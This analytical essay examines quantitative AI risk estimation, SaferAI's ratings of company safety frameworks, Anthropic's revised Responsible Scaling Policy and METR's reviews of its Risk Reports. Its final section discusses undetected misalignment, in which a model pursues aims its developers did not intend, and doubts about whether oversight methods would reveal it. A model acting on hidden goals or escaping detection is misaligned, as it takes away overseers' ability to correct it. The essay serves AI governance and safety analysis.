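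A company could also give the estimates a smaller role. It would set a tolerance and use rough risk estimates to help decide where its capability thresholds belong, but rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. This is close to what Campos and colleagues propose, since their triggers are also test scores, but their framework requires the estimate of residual risk to be below the tolerance. In the more cautious version, the estimate is one of several reasons for placing a threshold where it is. A bad estimate therefore does less damage, but outsiders also have less basis for holding the company to account. While estimates are as poor as they are now, the cautious version seems the better guide to individual decisions.

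### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI replies that nuclear power also started with poor estimates. According to its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, American regulators once relied on physical barriers to contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were improbable, so they needed to estimate the probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to do so. SaferAI argues that because the study put its assumptions in writing, critics could challenge specific ones and later engineers could improve on them.

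The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists the criticisms the study received, including unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review. The study's origin was also awkward because, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. In September 1978, an outside panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis published its review (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", as the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts, and criticised a summary whose "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. In 1979 the NRC partly rejected the study and told its staff to use such methods with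 caution.

Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It involved a small coolant leak and operator mistakes, both of which the study had drawn attention to, while regulators had concentrated on more dramatic failures. The accident restored the study's reputation, and its approach became a foundation of nuclear safety regulation.

SaferAI tells this history accurately, but the history supports only part of its argument. Scrutiny had nearly ended the method's use before an accident revived it, and AI developers can hardly plan on learning from the kind of event they are trying to prevent. The accident also vindicated the study's account of what could go wrong but not its probabilities, because one damaged reactor cannot show whether such accidents happen once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in 10,000. A company could therefore learn a good deal from building risk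 models, such as which steps of an attack to guard, well before it could trust their total risk estimates enough to compare them with a tolerance.

### Turning hacking scores into probabilities

AI's progress in this direction is easiest to judge in cybersecurity. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for panels of experts, lists cyberattacks among the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling. The February 2025 framework suggested asking experts which hacking task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's odds of deploying malware in a large company by ten percentage points. A month later, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot of a very similar approach.

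They told cybersecurity experts that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success at this step. For each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance if that task were the hardest its model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

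These figures come from only five experts. Seven finished, but Murray and his co-authors excluded two for misreading the question. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that real malware development was too messy for puzzles to be much of a guide to it. On a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the first group's final estimates ranged from 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the second group estimated 33%.

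That disagreement would have mattered to a company choosing a KRI threshold. The first group's average had already passed the ten-point mark on a task that took humans 42 minutes, while the second group's had not reached it on the four-hour task. Better measurements of the model would not have resolved the disagreement, because both groups were looking at the same results.

In December 2025, SaferAI and its collaborators published a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), and the companion cyber study applied it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars, first without AI and then with models of increasing ability. They then ran a simulation that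 repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of possible yearly losses.

Human experts estimated only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists and nine took part, each making 50 estimates per round. According to SaferAI's post, one such exercise costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight attacks, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

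The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times larger. In the invented example, if the chance of success were ten times higher than estimated, the share of help that safeguards must block would rise from 56% to 96%.

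The study found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues suspect that the way the estimates were made also contributed to the fall. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

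Some results are useful even without exact numbers. In the human-estimated case, risk rose much more steeply with scores on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, than with scores on Cybench. The framework's fictional example uses Cybench, so a company that followed it would have been monitoring the less informative test.

Both studies also leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, which amounts to setting *b* at zero. They can therefore help a developer set a capability threshold, but not estimate how much a given level of security or filtering would reduce the risk. The December study also assumes that defenders' behaviour stays constant, although companies would presumably improve their defences if losses mounted.

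A commenter on SaferAI's post, posting as Fabien, thought such omissions mattered more than any error in the individual steps. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, easy targets run out, and governments may step in. He would rather show experts the model and ask them what yearly damage they expect, since they can take all of this into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. Fabien called ease of agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

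SaferAI accepted that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they treat attackers and defenders as static. It hopes to ask experts both broad and narrow questions and use the broad answers to correct the narrow ones, but has lacked the time and money. It also hasn't yet checked its models against records of real attacks. Other groups have begun similar work, including the research centre GovAI, whose *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading, data-destroying software. SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

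## Checking what companies have committed to

Even a good risk estimate restrains a company only if the company has promised to act on it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI turned the February 2025 framework into a marking scheme to assess how much twelve companies had promised. The March 2026 version of their study uses 65 criteria, each with a checklist. Each company gets a mark from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with an explanation and supporting quotations from the company's safety framework. The criteria have different weights but form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting a tolerance), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

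One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind got 10% because it mentions a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than optional ones such as "we may consider".

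| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
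| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median is 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. The gap is widest in governance, where combining the best practices would earn 75% and the median company earns 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt them now. Stelling and colleagues suspect that risk analysis is harder to fix because the methods may not exist yet.

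The 51% is probably a little low. It includes a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's own score. But Meta did better than OpenAI at setting a tolerance, and G42 did much better at stating how secure a model must be, so a company that combined the best of all three would score more than 28%.

### Limits of the ratings

Anthropic has the highest mark for safeguards, but the marks assess companies' documents, and a company can fail to do what its document describes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned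 off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model.

The marks can also be too low, since a company may do more than it promises. A company also earns marks for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. For example, it could score well for defining its capability thresholds clearly, even if it set them too high to identify a dangerous model.

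Scoring also involves judgement. Two researchers checked every mark for consistency, but the study's text and tables differ in places. Meta's mark for risk analysis appears as both 27% and 30%, and G42's mark for governance as both 38% and 42%. Stelling and colleagues note that another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments, whereas other raters also count things like safety research.

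A more basic limit is that SaferAI measures companies against its own framework. A company that modelled itself on the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines without probabilistic risk assessment, would lose marks for having no numerical tolerance. A low score therefore shows that a company has not promised to manage risk the way SaferAI recommends, not that its models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

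SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third. The study discloses this, and the median would still be 18% without G42. The conflict matters more for the 51% ceiling, because some of the evidence that companies can already do better comes from a document SaferAI worked on. For instance, G42 got 90% for its management risk committee, while the next best company got 25%.

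### The xAI score

In SaferAI's earlier ratings, from July 2025, xAI had the lowest overall score of five companies but by far the highest for setting a risk tolerance. It scored 57% on that measure, compared with 24% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 7% for Anthropic and 3% for Google DeepMind, according to the score sheet published by the Future of Life Institute.

Most of that mark came from three criteria of equal weight. xAI got 90% for describing a tolerance in words, 75% for attaching a probability to a scenario or otherwise making it partly numerical, and 50% for fully combining numerical severity and probability. Anthropic got 25%, 0% and 0% on the same criteria. The rest was for consulting the public or regulators and for justifying departures from other industries' norms, where all five companies got zero.

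xAI's score had fallen to 13% by the March 2026 study, which covers the company's August 2025 framework. The framework addresses weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It specifies how bad an event must be to count, but not what probability xAI will accept. A company could use the same wording whether it accepted a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten yearly chance of such an event.

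The marking also seems to have become stricter. In July 2025 the first criterion required a tolerance for "most" risks. In the later study it requires one for all risks, and xAI scored 50% because it has none for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues list the changes to xAI's framework that lowered its marks, and none concerns the tolerance. They describe their method as fixed over time, but these two scores are hard to compare.

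Meta scores highest on setting a tolerance in the later study, with 22%. The low scores are less damning than they sound, because the scheme gives most of the marks for things no company does. Under the July weights, which also fit the later marks, a perfect description in words would earn only about 27%. The result mainly shows that none of the twelve companies states a probability. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not state what chance of this it would accept.

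xAI needed more than a probability in its risk tolerance. In July 2025 it scored only 10% for using risk models to show that its capability thresholds and safeguards kept risk within its tolerance, and 10% for its policy on pausing when safeguards fall short. Its later framework lists five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best published risk model in any of the frameworks. But no company, including xAI, publishes probabilities for its risk models. Even if xAI said it would accept a 0.1% yearly chance of 100 deaths, nobody could use its framework to work out whether a given model stayed within that limit.

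Google DeepMind had the opposite result in July. It got 90% for showing that its thresholds kept risk below a tolerance, but only 3% for having a tolerance. The 90% score looks too generous, since a company can hardly show that it is within a limit it has not set. That score fell to 50% in the later study.

### Vague promises and California's SB 53

Companies are just as vague about safeguards. Stelling and colleagues object to three habits. First, companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Second, they promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, as when Google DeepMind refers to "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". Third, they measure risk against competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that matched a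 dangerous rival might not cross it. Anthropic's policy at the time said that if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards.

Some wording has become weaker with revision. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" do so if monitoring after release shows a need. Version 2.0 also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Without that figure, an outsider would have to argue about what the threshold means before checking a measurement against it.

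These details now have legal consequences. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to pause when its safeguards let through more than 1% of harmful requests, it has clearly broken its promise if they let through 5% and it carries on. But if it says only that it "may consider" pausing, it can consider this briefly, do nothing, and still have done what it said.

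The law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. A company worried about fines can respond by keeping its promises or by writing looser ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments create liability, but see this as part of the commitments' purpose. This is a fair argument that companies should write detailed commitments, but it gives them no incentive to do so, and a regulator who wanted numerical tolerances would probably have to require them.

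### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3

Anthropic's RSP shows what can happen to a precise promise when a company no longer thinks it can keep it. The first large revision, in October 2024, introduced what Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called a "more flexible and nuanced approach". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the result "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous", and complained that employees would now design evaluations as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

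Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Two new documents are meant to compensate. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic has since amended the policy again, including its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

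Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, it might be impossible for one company to achieve the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models.

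Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and now thought it had been a mistake to let people see them as promises to stop even if other companies did not. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, its models would cross thresholds that called for protection against states. He saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to much the same effect. He argued that less careful companies would treat such a pause as an opportunity. He also thought the prospect of a pause was affecting Anthropic's judgement. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable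 decisions.

This is a serious problem for Papadatos's approach too. The framework he wrote with Campos and others also requires a developer to pause if it cannot bring the estimated risk within the tolerance. If Karnofsky is right, a company facing a pause at 1% would be under pressure to produce an estimate of 0.9%. The estimate would be easier to distort than a test score, since it depends on many uncertain judgements about attackers. An independent body could make the estimates instead, as Campos proposed in 2023, but this would not stop competitors from continuing.

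Karnofsky also rejects the framework's starting point. He thinks companies make the most progress with ambitious but achievable goals, and that this is incompatible with deriving goals from "the abstract question of how to keep absolute risk at low levels". His experience with the RSP supports the claim about achievable goals, since Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for weapons when it had a demanding target within reach, but had no clear plan for more distant targets.

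The second part doesn't follow as easily, because a company can work towards achievable goals and still publish the level of risk it considers acceptable. If it exceeds that level, it can say so and explain why it is continuing. Under Version 3, the Risk Reports are already supposed to do something similar for safeguards by describing where Anthropic falls short of its recommendations for the industry. A tolerance would show how much risk the shortfall leaves. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces a pause, and the same should hold for a numerical risk level.

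Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post giving their own views, at first disliked the change but became more positive about it. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would escape by arguing that it added only a little risk. They still worried mainly that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress.

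Papadatos and his co-authors on the SaferAI study comment only briefly on version 3 of Anthropic's framework, noting that it removed the pause commitment. They credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, whereas they say xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Their marks for Anthropic apply to version 2.2, from May 2025.

### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

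The Risk Reports bring Anthropic closer to the kind of estimate SaferAI wants. But according to Karnofsky, a Risk Report should describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is", without having to show that the company has met a standard. A report therefore doesn't have to show that the risk is within a set tolerance.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses words rather than numbers for its main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report rates it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe form of misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model does have it, the report rates protections "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, there is a 0.4% chance that a model has the problem and the protections would fail. If "very unlikely"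 means 5% instead, the chance is 2%. Campos made the same complaint about the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", but a reader who does not know what these terms mean cannot tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined whether the evidence supports these ratings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher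 risk. If they are right, the rating could become wrong as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. By November, METR had much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November,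 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Under the February version of its policy, reaching the threshold for automated research commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, which it can revise. The previous version required the company, at an earlier research threshold, to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
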